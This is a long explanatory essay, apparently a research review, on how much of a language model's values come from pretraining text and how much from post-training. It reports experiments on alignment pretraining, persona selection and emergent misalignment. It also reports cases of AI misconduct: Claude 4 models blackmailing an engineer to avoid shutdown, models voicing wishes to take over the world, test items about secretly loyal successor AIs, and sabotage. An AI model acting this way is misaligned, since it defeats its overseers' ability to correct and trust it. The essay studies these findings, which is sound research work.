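He wants AI to learn as people do because nobody can list everything that human values contain. A camera copies a painting's colours exactly but loses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. Repainting it reproduces the colours less accurately but keeps some of the texture, even if nobody thought to ask for it. Pretraining fits this analogy awkwardly. It works from people's finished writing, as the camera works from the finished canvas, and it keeps whatever shows up in text.

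Even if childhood is the right comparison, Pope uses shard theory to claim only that prediction plus reinforcement is the kind of process that can produce real values. He doesn't think the theory can rule out evil, because some people are evil.

### Whether prediction can supply values

The 2022 version of shard theory complicates this comparison. It held that a baby learns a model of the room through prediction and comes to want the juice through reward. Taken literally, this implies that a base model, which has never received a reward, knows a great deal about juice, friendship and cruelty but has no values about any of them.

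By 2023 Pope was using a wider idea of values. He told Filan that people's values include both their preferences when they compare plans and their prior over plans, which makes some plans come to mind much more readily than others. If you ask someone how to get their mother out of a burning building, they think of firefighters and not of an explosion, though that would get her out too. If you tell someone that experimenters are breeding beetles and penalising the groups that multiply too fast, they will probably guess that the beetles hold back for the good of the group. That guess is bad biology, but it shows what sort of solution seems fitting to them.

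A language model picks up such a prior in pretraining. Suppose a model suggests calling the fire brigade with probability 0.95, running in with a wet blanket with probability 0.049, and blowing up the building with probability 0.001. A careless judge gives 1 point to any plan that gets the mother out, and all three do. The average score is then 1, so every update has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0, and the model keeps suggesting the fire brigade. The concern for the mother's life came from the people who wrote the text, because the judge scored all three plans the same. If the explosion scored slightly higher for being quicker, reinforcement would eventually favour it, though slowly at first, since the model proposes it only once in a thousand tries.

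Filan objected that plans also come to mind because they are familiar or easy, and that such habits are hardly values. Pope suggested that values differ from other habits partly because other people encourage them and partly because we endorse them when we think about them. You'd probably accept a pill that made you better at JavaScript than at Python, but not one that made you a worse person. A base model does badly on this test because it tends to continue a story in the same spirit, whether kind or cruel, and nothing in pretraining rewards it for protecting either tendency.

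Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, went further in 2023, though he warned that his theory was speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. He thinks that human values are mostly concepts in language. A child learns what "fair", "loyal" and "selfish" mean largely by predicting what people say, as a language model does, and also learns which of these words tend to appear with "good". Hunger and cold produce strong reward signals, but innate reward gives little guidance most of the time to someone with food and a home. That person tends to ask what they *should* do instead, and answers with concepts absorbed from their culture. The cortex can also feed these concepts back into the brain's reward system, so that someone comes to find fairness rewarding in itself and habitually thinks in those terms.

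A concept can therefore become attractive purely by association. Language models represent concepts as positions in a space, and Millidge thinks the brain does something similar. Suppose that "fairness" sits at (1, 0), "thrift" sits at (0.2, 0.98), and a person's liking for a concept equals its first coordinate. Fairness scores 1 and thrift scores 0.2. After a year of speeches that mention the two together, thrift might move to (0.7, 0.71) and score 0.7, although nobody has rewarded this person for being thrifty. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way, and that it explains why people's opinions on logically unrelated political questions tend to be correlated.

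If Millidge is right, pretraining on human text already gives a model human-like value concepts, and those concepts should improve as models do. Developers still have to tie the model's behaviour to the right concepts and make sure that link holds under pressure. Millidge was least sure about the first step. He also thought models have one advantage over people, because a model has no hunger or fear pulling against the values it learns and so might act on what people say is right instead of copying what they do.

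Language can't be the whole explanation, though, because babies and dogs get attached to people without it. Understanding a value also doesn't mean having it, since a good liar can understand honesty without valuing it. Byrnes looks for the source of human values in innate drives, and Millidge calls this perhaps his strongest disagreement with Byrnes. Millidge's view would imply that a language model has most of the material for human values after pretraining and that this material still needs to be connected, while Byrnes's would imply that the text never contained what makes people care about each other.

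### A stand-in for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compares pretraining to evolution rather than to childhood. In October 2025 he pointed out to Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned from reward. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing as evolution shaped it to. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, so they create a starting point by training models to imitate documents from the internet, which Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". He says the resulting models are closer to ghosts than to animals, since they are purely digital and mimic people.

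Patel objected that evolution doesn't pass on knowledge the way pretraining does. By his count, human DNA holds about three gigabytes, or under one gigabyte if each of its four letters is stored in two bits. A brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, so genes can't list their strengths and must instead encode a way of learning. Karpathy mostly agreed, but he thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds general machinery, such as the ability to pick up a new pattern from the text in front of the model (in-context learning). He'd like to keep the machinery and remove some of the facts, which he suspects are holding models back.

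If pretraining stands in for evolution, reinforcement learning should be the part of training that resembles a human life. Karpathy doubts this because he thinks people use reinforcement learning mostly for physical skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees because he predicts people better, himself included, when he assumes they use it for solving problems too. That is weak evidence, but Najar and colleagues' symbol game supports him a little, since players learned from their wins and losses, and choosing a symbol takes no physical skill.

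The reinforcement stage also looks unlike the way people learn during their lives. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, whereas people don't need a special phase to rehearse every program they might ever use. Two months later, Amodei answered that developers don't aim to cover every skill. An early OpenAI model trained on a narrow collection of fiction generalised poorly, while its successor, trained on a broad sample of the web, generalised far better, and he expects varied reinforcement tasks to have the same effect. He places both pretraining and reinforcement somewhere between evolution and what people learn in a lifetime. He places in-context learning somewhere between people's long-term and short-term learning, so on his view none of the stages corresponds exactly to a childhood.

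Comparing pretraining to evolution gives the lifetime-learning argument some support, since it explains why a model can begin reinforcement learning with so much already in place. But the argument traces human kindness to rewards that evolution supplied, such as the pleasure of a friend's smile. Pretraining teaches a model what smiles mean, while its developers choose the rewards. Unlike a baby, a base model starts post-training with opinions learned from many people and, as far as anyone can tell, no drives.

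### No counterpart at all

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025, "I don't think there is a human analog to pre-training" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever said that pretraining is an attempt to fill the role of both but differs a lot from each. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows far less, but in Sutskever's opinion knows that smaller amount more deeply.

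Sutskever was also unsure whether pretraining could supply what emotions do for people. He recalled reading about a man whose brain damage had left him without any feelings. The man could still talk fluently and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever compared emotion to what reinforcement learning researchers call a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. He suspected that evolution hard-wired some of this in people. The brain damage story is a single case recalled from memory, and it is about making decisions more than about caring for anyone. But it suggests that someone can keep their knowledge and lose much of their ability to act on it, which seems closer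 to the shard theory of 2022 than to Millidge's view.

Sutskever finds people's social desires harder to explain. Genes can attach reward to a smell because the nose has a sensor for it, but there is no sensor for being well regarded by others. A large part of the brain has to work that out. He considered whether genes might reward activity at a fixed place in the brain, but rejected the idea because children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the other half.

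Pope thinks people with half a brain show that ordinary learning arrives at human morality quite easily, whereas Sutskever thinks evolution very reliably makes people care about how others see them, by means that nobody has identified. The evidence fits both views, because these people have unusual brains but ordinary genes and ordinary families. A language model has no genes and encounters family life only through text. If Pope is right, that text might be enough for it to learn human morality, but if Sutskever is right, the model could lack what makes people care.

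If pretraining has no counterpart in human life, the human case shows that learning can produce minds that care, but it is little evidence about whether any particular stage of training will. Sutskever still draws on humans to explain how an AI might come to care. He suggests that humans feel some empathy for animals because the brain models others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, which is the most efficient way to do it. A sentient AI might come to care about sentient life in the same way. This argument is about how a mind represents others, so it doesn't depend on matching stages of training to stages of life.

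### Goals as predictions

Shard theory and Millidge's account both require reward to connect what someone knows to what they do. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats wanting as a kind of predicting. In this theory, the brain has a model of what it expects to sense and tries to keep the mismatch small. It can change its expectations to fit the senses, which is perception, or change the world to fit its expectations, which is action.

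Suppose your body expects a temperature of 37°C and its sensors read 36°C. According to the theory, the brain averages the two, weighting each by how reliable it takes it to be. If the expectation has a weight of 9 and the sensors a weight of 1, the result is (9 × 37 + 1 × 36) / 10 = 36.9°C. That is 0.9 degrees above the sensor reading, and you can close the gap by putting on a jumper. With equal weights, the result would be 36.5°C and you would have less reason to put one on. On this account, a goal is an expectation you hold so firmly that the evidence barely changes it.

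*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023), by alignment researcher Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, contrasts active inference with the popular view of language models as simulators, which imitate whatever produced a text and don't act on the world. The writer who proposed that view replied that human intelligence also seems to come largely from self-supervised prediction, which puts people closer to language models than the contrast suggests. Later that year, in *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit concluded that language models fit the theory of active inference in most respects, but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects of their actions. In pretraining, a model gets no feedback on what its own words led to.

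If goals are predictions, pretraining could give a model goals without any reward. The question for people would then be which expectations they hold firmly and where those came from. Some are presumably innate, like the expectation of a certain body temperature, and others come from upbringing. The theory also treats perceiving and acting symmetrically, and this is unusually literal in a language model, which reads and writes with the same probabilities. But a base model seems to hold few expectations firmly, since a different opening paragraph is enough to change most of what it expects.

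That could change if the loop between models' actions and their inputs closes. Part of this loop already exists, because agents read the results of their own commands, and new models learn from a web that earlier models helped to write. Kulveit expects a tighter loop to make models more aware of themselves and to give them a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan 2024), he said the comparison leads to the question of what happens if the loop closes.

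A well-known objection to active inference is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise would stay in a dark, quiet room forever. Defenders reply that the creature also expects to be fed, so staying there would soon surprise it. This reply assumes that the creature's wants are already built into its expectations. Evolution could have done this for animals, but a language model gets its expectations from text, which describes many things that people hope will never happen.

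## How much of a model's values is set by the text it learns from

If a model gets its values mostly from text, changing the text should change what the model does. Researchers can test this by training several versions of a model that differ only in their training text.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues ran an early experiment in 2023 with the labelling method that Pope liked. A model trained this way still learns from unpleasant text, but also learns to distinguish it from other text. Later experiments add text to the training data or remove it, and most focus on text about AI.

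### What models learn about AI

People often write about AI turning against them, in novels, films, and papers by researchers who worry about it. In 2025 Turner suggested that this writing might be self-fulfilling, because a model learns from it how AI systems behave, later learns that it is an AI system, and behaves that way.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test. The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model got ordinary text. For the second, they removed about 9% of the data to exclude most text about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The third and fourth got the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI does something harmful in the third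 model's documents and behaves well in the fourth's, often after considering the harmful option.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it would help an AI pursue its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly faithful to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

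| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Harmful AI added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The differences in the first two columns come from prediction alone, although the 2022 version of shard theory implies that a base model has no values. Byrnes's description of pretraining fits these results better. If a model has learned that AI systems behave well, and the prompt describes it as an AI, it answers as a well-behaved AI would. The test may show nothing more than that, since a base model would presumably answer differently if the prompt described a villain.

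The 36-point drop was probably also partly due to how closely the documents matched the test. Stories about friendly AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well. The synthetic documents also barely changed the models' scores on questions about the five standard personality traits.

All four models then went through the same post-training, supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The gap between the first and fourth models shrank from 36 points to 22, so about 60% of the effect remained. The fourth model got slightly worse, perhaps because most of the safety examples in post-training were about refusing dangerous requests from users, and hardly any were about an AI deceiving people or seeking power. Surprisingly, the model with the harmful documents ended up better than the ordinary one. The researchers suspect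 that bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model has learned clearly what it looks like. But when they added the harmful documents only near the end of pretraining, the finished models still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time.

### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model*, by three Anthropic researchers (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), offers an explanation, which it credits largely to earlier writers, of why documents about imaginary AI systems would affect how a real one answers. Predicting text well requires modelling the people in it. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. So pretraining teaches a language model to play a huge range of characters, and post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines are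 the chatbot's answers. Because the Assistant is an AI, whatever the model learned about AI characters affects how it plays the part.

The most striking evidence is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to simple coding requests. The models then expressed desires to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, though the fine-tuning examples contained no such statements. According to Marks and colleagues, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and someone who secretly adds security holes to other people's programs probably has other bad traits.

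Suppose, using invented numbers, that before fine-tuning the model treats the Assistant as careful with probability 0.98, careless with probability 0.015 and malicious with probability 0.005. Suppose also that these characters would leave a security hole in a given program with probability 0.001, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. After each insecure program, we multiply each character's probability by its chance of writing that program, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

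| Insecure programs in training | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| One | 12% | 53% | 35% |
| Two | 0.03% | 43% | 57% |
| Five | almost 0 | 9% | 91% |

The malicious character also lies and threatens people, so lies and threats become more likely too. If the user in every training example asks for insecure code, all three characters would write it, so their probabilities don't change. Researchers have tried this, calling it inoculation prompting, and the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

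Real fine-tuning adjusts parameters and doesn't explicitly do this calculation, but there is evidence that something similar happens inside models. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by breaking its internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to stand for one concept each. One feature became more active in the misaligned versions and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this feature. So the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on what the model had learned about such characters in pretraining.

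Chatbots also make mistakes that only make sense for a human character. When Claude explains why people crave sugar, it mentions "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver the order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see what training reward would have encouraged that claim.

Marks and colleagues advise developers to think about training somewhat as parents and teachers think about children, but their reason differs from the one in the lifetime-learning argument. Pope and Turner expected human-like results from a learning process like the human one. On the persona account, the Assistant comes out human-like because the model built it from descriptions of humans, even if the training process is quite unlike growing up. Emergent misalignment counts a little against the comparison with human learning,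 since a programmer who writes sloppy code for a month doesn't usually conclude that they must want to take over the world.

### What the persona account leaves out

Some of what models do doesn't look like the behaviour of any character. Models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, given contradictory answers about whether 3 + 5 is 8, and stopped following their rules when given strings of gibberish. Marks and colleagues think that in these cases the model is still trying to play the Assistant but playing it badly, like an author who makes a scientist say something false by mistake. That is plausible for arithmetic. But if any inhuman behaviour can be explained as playing the Assistant badly, it is hard to say what would refute the account.

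In one experiment, researchers wrote a user's message offering Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it liked if a coin came up heads and a task it disliked if it came up tails. They stopped just before the result and had the model continue the user's message. In one case it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave each about an even chance. So the Assistant's preferences had spread to text that wasn't the Assistant's, which selecting a character doesn't by itself predict. Post-trained models also contain a few features that their base models lack, many of them related to refusing requests. In one study these made up less than 1% of all features.

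A good character may also not be enough to make a good system. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob honestly doesn't know, but the user is still deceived, and the mechanism that switches characters has no personality to inspect.

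In a further experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, giving models a better starting character through documents about well-behaved AI did not protect them from emergent misalignment either. The invented numbers suggest how this can happen even if the persona account is right. If one bad example cuts the probability of a careful character from 98% to 12%, raising the starting probability to 99.9% delays the change by very little.

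Marks and colleagues don't claim that the persona account is complete. Chess and Go programs reached superhuman strength through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without characters to draw on. Some people see a language model as a neutral simulator whose characters have all the goals, while others see it as an alien mind wearing the Assistant as a mask, and there are views in between. The researchers expect that much more post-training could make the persona account less accurate, though they saw no sign of this during 2025, when post-training grew a lot.

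### When values appear in training

If pretraining supplies the characters, they should already exist in a base model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for them at 17 points during the pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They had the model continue passages about a man called Alex, who in one version intends to cause harm and in another is harmless, and recorded its internal activity. The difference gives a direction for cruelty:

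direction = average activity as cruel Alex − average activity as harmless Alex

Adding this direction to the model's activity while it wrote made it crueller after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's writing was too incoherent for the test to work, so the direction may have formed earlier. The early direction only loosely resembled the final one (a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but directions from the earliest stages could still make the finished chat model crueller. Sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and rudeness gave similar results, while humour had barely appeared by the end of pretraining.

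That 0.22% is about 13 billion tokens, which is dozens of times more language than a person takes in by the age of twenty. A model that can play a cruel character isn't necessarily inclined to, just as a novelist can write one without being cruel. The study is good evidence that the characters a model plays after post-training come from pretraining, but much weaker evidence about how often it will play a particular one when nobody pushes it.

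Pushing the model worked less well after some stages of post-training than others. Supervised fine-tuning reduced only rudeness. DPO accounted for most of the reduction in cruelty and sycophancy, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had little further effect.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, got what looks like the opposite result. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models throughout post-training with 550 questions on 11 contentious topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. On Alpaca,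 a set of synthetic instructions, the share of neutral answers hardly changed and the share of supportive ones rose by 15 points.

The preference training that followed mostly moved answers by less than 15 points, though one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take much the same stance, so training on them does little to change a model's stance. When they built pairs that differed in stance, preference training could shift the models' views, in ways that depended on the method.

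This also explains why the two studies seem to disagree. Olmo 3's preference data included many pairs that contrasted harmful answers with harmless ones, so DPO changed the model's values on cruelty. The pairs in *Value Drifts* contrasted helpful answers with less helpful ones and hardly addressed immigration. A model's values on a topic seem to shift during whichever training stage contains a clear contrast on that topic.

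WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be noncommittal, and the models trained on them became noncommittal too. They learned this stance from text introduced after pretraining. This still counts as imitation for the lifetime-learning argument, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction rule as pretraining. It is debatable whether neutrality on immigration is a value or just a polite manner that the models picked up with the answers.

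### Falling back on pretraining

The effects of post-training may be less durable than those of pretraining. Ji and colleagues (2025) argue that models are elastic, meaning that later training pulls them back towards what they learned in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) summarises the theory, which treats a trained model as a compressed copy of its data. Further fine-tuning worsens the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* had 550 billion tokens of pretraining and midtraining and about 4 billion of supervised fine-tuning. If the theory applied exactly, later training would worsen their fit to the fine-tuning data about 140 times as fast as their fit to the earlier data. Other researchers found that ten hostile examples can be enough to undo a model's safety training, which supports the general idea.

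Anthropic found behavior that looks like reversion in its own models. In a fictional test, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the training rewards had accidentally encouraged the behavior, it had spread from some other part of training, or safety training had left a gap that pretraining filled. They mainly favored the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, while the test gave Claude tools to use. They think the model, in that unfamiliar setting, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test about sabotage, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

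Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. They also report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and that behaviour improved during reinforcement learning even without the documents. That makes it less likely that the rewards had caused the blackmail.

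But adding text can reduce a behaviour even if the opposite kind of text didn't cause it. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the cause more directly by removing text about AI, which lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. This suggests that the existing text is part of the cause, at least in small models.

Other results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest that models learn more from explanations than from examples. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude declined to misbehave, in situations very like the test, reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which Claude also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a moral dilemma worked about as well as the best of these sets with a small fraction of the data, though they were much less like the test. If a value is a lasting influence across many situations, training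 on these conversations is closer to teaching a value than training on the test would be.

### Text from the start or at the end

Developers would much rather add a few documents at the end of pretraining than start again. How well this works by comparison depends on whether the model is tested before or after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding the good documents only in a short final stage cut the base model's misaligned choices to about 1%, a better result than spreading ten times as many throughout pretraining. After post-training, that model's rate rose to 15%, slightly worse than the 13% for the model that had seen such documents throughout. Adding them only in midtraining gave 6% before post-training and 24% after.

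Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested the effect of timing more cleanly. They had a model write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging the contents by a written list of values. They then trained 3-billion-parameter models, some with these comments throughout pretraining and others with them only at the end. Both groups learned from the same tokens, and all the models then got the same fine-tuning.

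The models that got the comments early followed the list of values better than the models that got them late. They also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in moral dilemmas about AI that the comments had never addressed. In a pair of smaller models, this gap was only about 4 points, so the benefit of starting early seems to grow with model size. Late comments helped models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, as well as early comments did or slightly better.

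The benefit on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers were in the same voice as the comments, as if the model had to connect the Assistant with the character in the comments. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular value, the early model still cited that value at about a fifth of its usual rate, while a model trained without the comments didn't cite it at all.

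Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining. That seems too strong, since they trained small models, scored them on the probabilities of fixed answers, and didn't try reinforcement learning. In another experiment, fine-tuning alone taught new rules perfectly well.

### Two per cent of the examples

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world of trading ships so that nothing in ordinary pretraining could influence the result. A model chooses which of five ships to send on a voyage. It can maximise profit or follow a charter with seven rules, but following the charter usually costs more. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another copy on the same amount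 about dispatchers who pursue profit.

Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. Such training leaves the model's existing leanings in place, as the careless judge does in the burning-building example. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time.

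The researchers next replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's preference for the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's preference for profit fell from 92% to 46%. In ordinary conversation, however, the charter model still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so someone who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

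The invented numbers for insecure code follow the same pattern. Examples that fit two motives equally well don't change the odds between them, and a few that fit only one can outweigh a great deal of earlier text. Text seems to have the most influence where later training has no relevant examples or only ambiguous ones. A chatbot meets many such cases, since nobody can write an example for every situation, but text's influence is still much weaker than an adult's loyalty to a friend is supposed to be.

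The charter text also helped only modestly with rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. When the examples covered five of the seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had trained on unrelated text. For a smaller model the figures were 37% and 26%. Both copies learned the five demonstrated rules fully, so fine-tuning could teach those without the charter text. If following a shipping rule doesn't count as a value, then the 90% result isn't evidence about values either.

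When the researchers switched to a different model and used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning, the charter text's advantage fell from 34 percentage points to 8. A version that reasoned in writing before choosing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the profitable ship.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a similar fading in a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers reused about 340 million tokens of documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained one copy of the model on the good documents, one on the bad documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, with reinforcement on checkable tasks but no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations,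 the good and bad documents usually made no consistent difference, and on one test the copy trained on the bad documents behaved better. On agentic tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

Anthropic's improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's mostly didn't. The most likely reason is that Anthropic's later training rewarded the same behaviour that its documents described, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. Baines and colleagues found that extra text works best when later training demonstrates what the text describes. This explanation is only a guess, because the document sets and tests also differed.

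Future models might also react differently to such documents. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises the speculative worry that a model that understands its situation well could work out that its developers had planted flattering stories about AI, and come to distrust them. None of these experiments tested for that.

### Why nobody can give a percentage

Even for small models, text can't be credited with a fixed share of a model's values, such as 70%, because the effect of post-training depends on the text that came before it. Asking for each stage's share is a bit like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length and how much from its width. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the same post-training lowered misaligned choices by 10 points in the ordinary model and by 24 in the model pretrained with harmful documents, but raised them by 4 in the model pretrained with good ones.

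Researchers can measure how much difference a particular change in training makes. In models of a few billion parameters, changes to the pretraining text strongly affect the answers the models choose, and part of this effect remains after fine-tuning and preference training. *Value Drifts* shows the same for fine-tuning data but doesn't vary pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* leave out reinforcement learning.

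There is much less evidence for the most capable models. The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI added documents to a model that had already finished pretraining. To find out what the original trillions of tokens contributed, a developer would have to pretrain a model of that size several times on different text and then vary the rewards. No developer is known to have done this.

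## How much reinforcement learning changes a pretrained model

The lifetime-learning argument is about reward, so if reward barely changes a language model, the argument has little to apply to. In July 2026 Byrnes argued again that today's models get most of their abilities from imitation. He doesn't deny that reinforcement learning makes them much better at mathematics and programming, but he claims it mostly makes them more reliable at using what they had already learned.

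### One bit after thousands of tokens

One reason to expect reinforcement learning to have a small effect is that reward carries little information. Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂(p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss gives one bit and a one-in-eight event gives three.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared pretraining with reinforcement learning in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Pretraining gives the model the true next token after every prediction. The model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, because that is how much information it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that already predicts well learns less, and Ord estimates that it gets about 3 bits per token during most of pretraining.

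In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model writes out its reasoning and then learns only whether its final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, so it learned less than 0.0001 bits per token. On a long programming task, a model might write a million tokens before the check. Ord concludes that a model can learn between a thousand and a million times less this way than in pretraining with the same amount of computing.

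Patel added a second problem in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. How much a verdict of "right" or "wrong" teaches depends on how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, seeing the correct answer gives −log₂(p) bits, while the verdict on its own answer gives, on average,

−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of success | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from the verdict |
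|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A model that nearly always fails learns almost nothing from another failure. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) shows how this happens in GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, none differs from the average, so the model doesn't change. With a success rate of 0.1% and eight attempts per group, every attempt fails in 99.2% of groups. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes.

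Ord notes that his numbers are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial marks could give more than one bit per attempt, and much of what pretraining teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

A one-bit reward can change a model's parameters in thousands of small ways at once, because training on it raises or lowers the probability of every token in the attempt. The number of bits in the reward limits how much the model can learn about which attempts succeed, but not how far its parameters can move.

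### 322 bits against 10

Byrnes used an invented example to divide the credit for an ability between the stages. Pretraining raises the chance of completing some task from almost nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement then raises it to 90%. He measures each stage's contribution as the logarithm of the improvement:

bits of selection = log₂(chance after ÷ chance before)

For reinforcement, this is log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) = log₂(900), or about 10 bits. Byrnes gives pretraining 322 bits, which requires a starting chance of 10⁻¹⁰⁰:

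log₂(10⁻³ ÷ 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = log₂(10⁹⁷) = 97 × 3.32 ≈ 322

A model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has a (10⁻⁵)²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing a particular 20-token answer. If a task needed only four particular tokens, the starting chance would be 10⁻²⁰, and pretraining would account for about 56 bits instead of 322. Pretraining contributes many more bits than reinforcement learning for almost any plausible starting chance.

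But most of those bits reflect the difference between language and random noise. A model needs to produce language for every task, so few of the 322 bits are specific to this one. The measure also doesn't track usefulness. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% adds only 0.15 bits, although it makes failures a hundred times rarer.

### What a base model can do with more attempts

The 0.1% in the example represents the empirical claim that base models can already solve, though rarely, the problems they seem to learn to solve through reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded.

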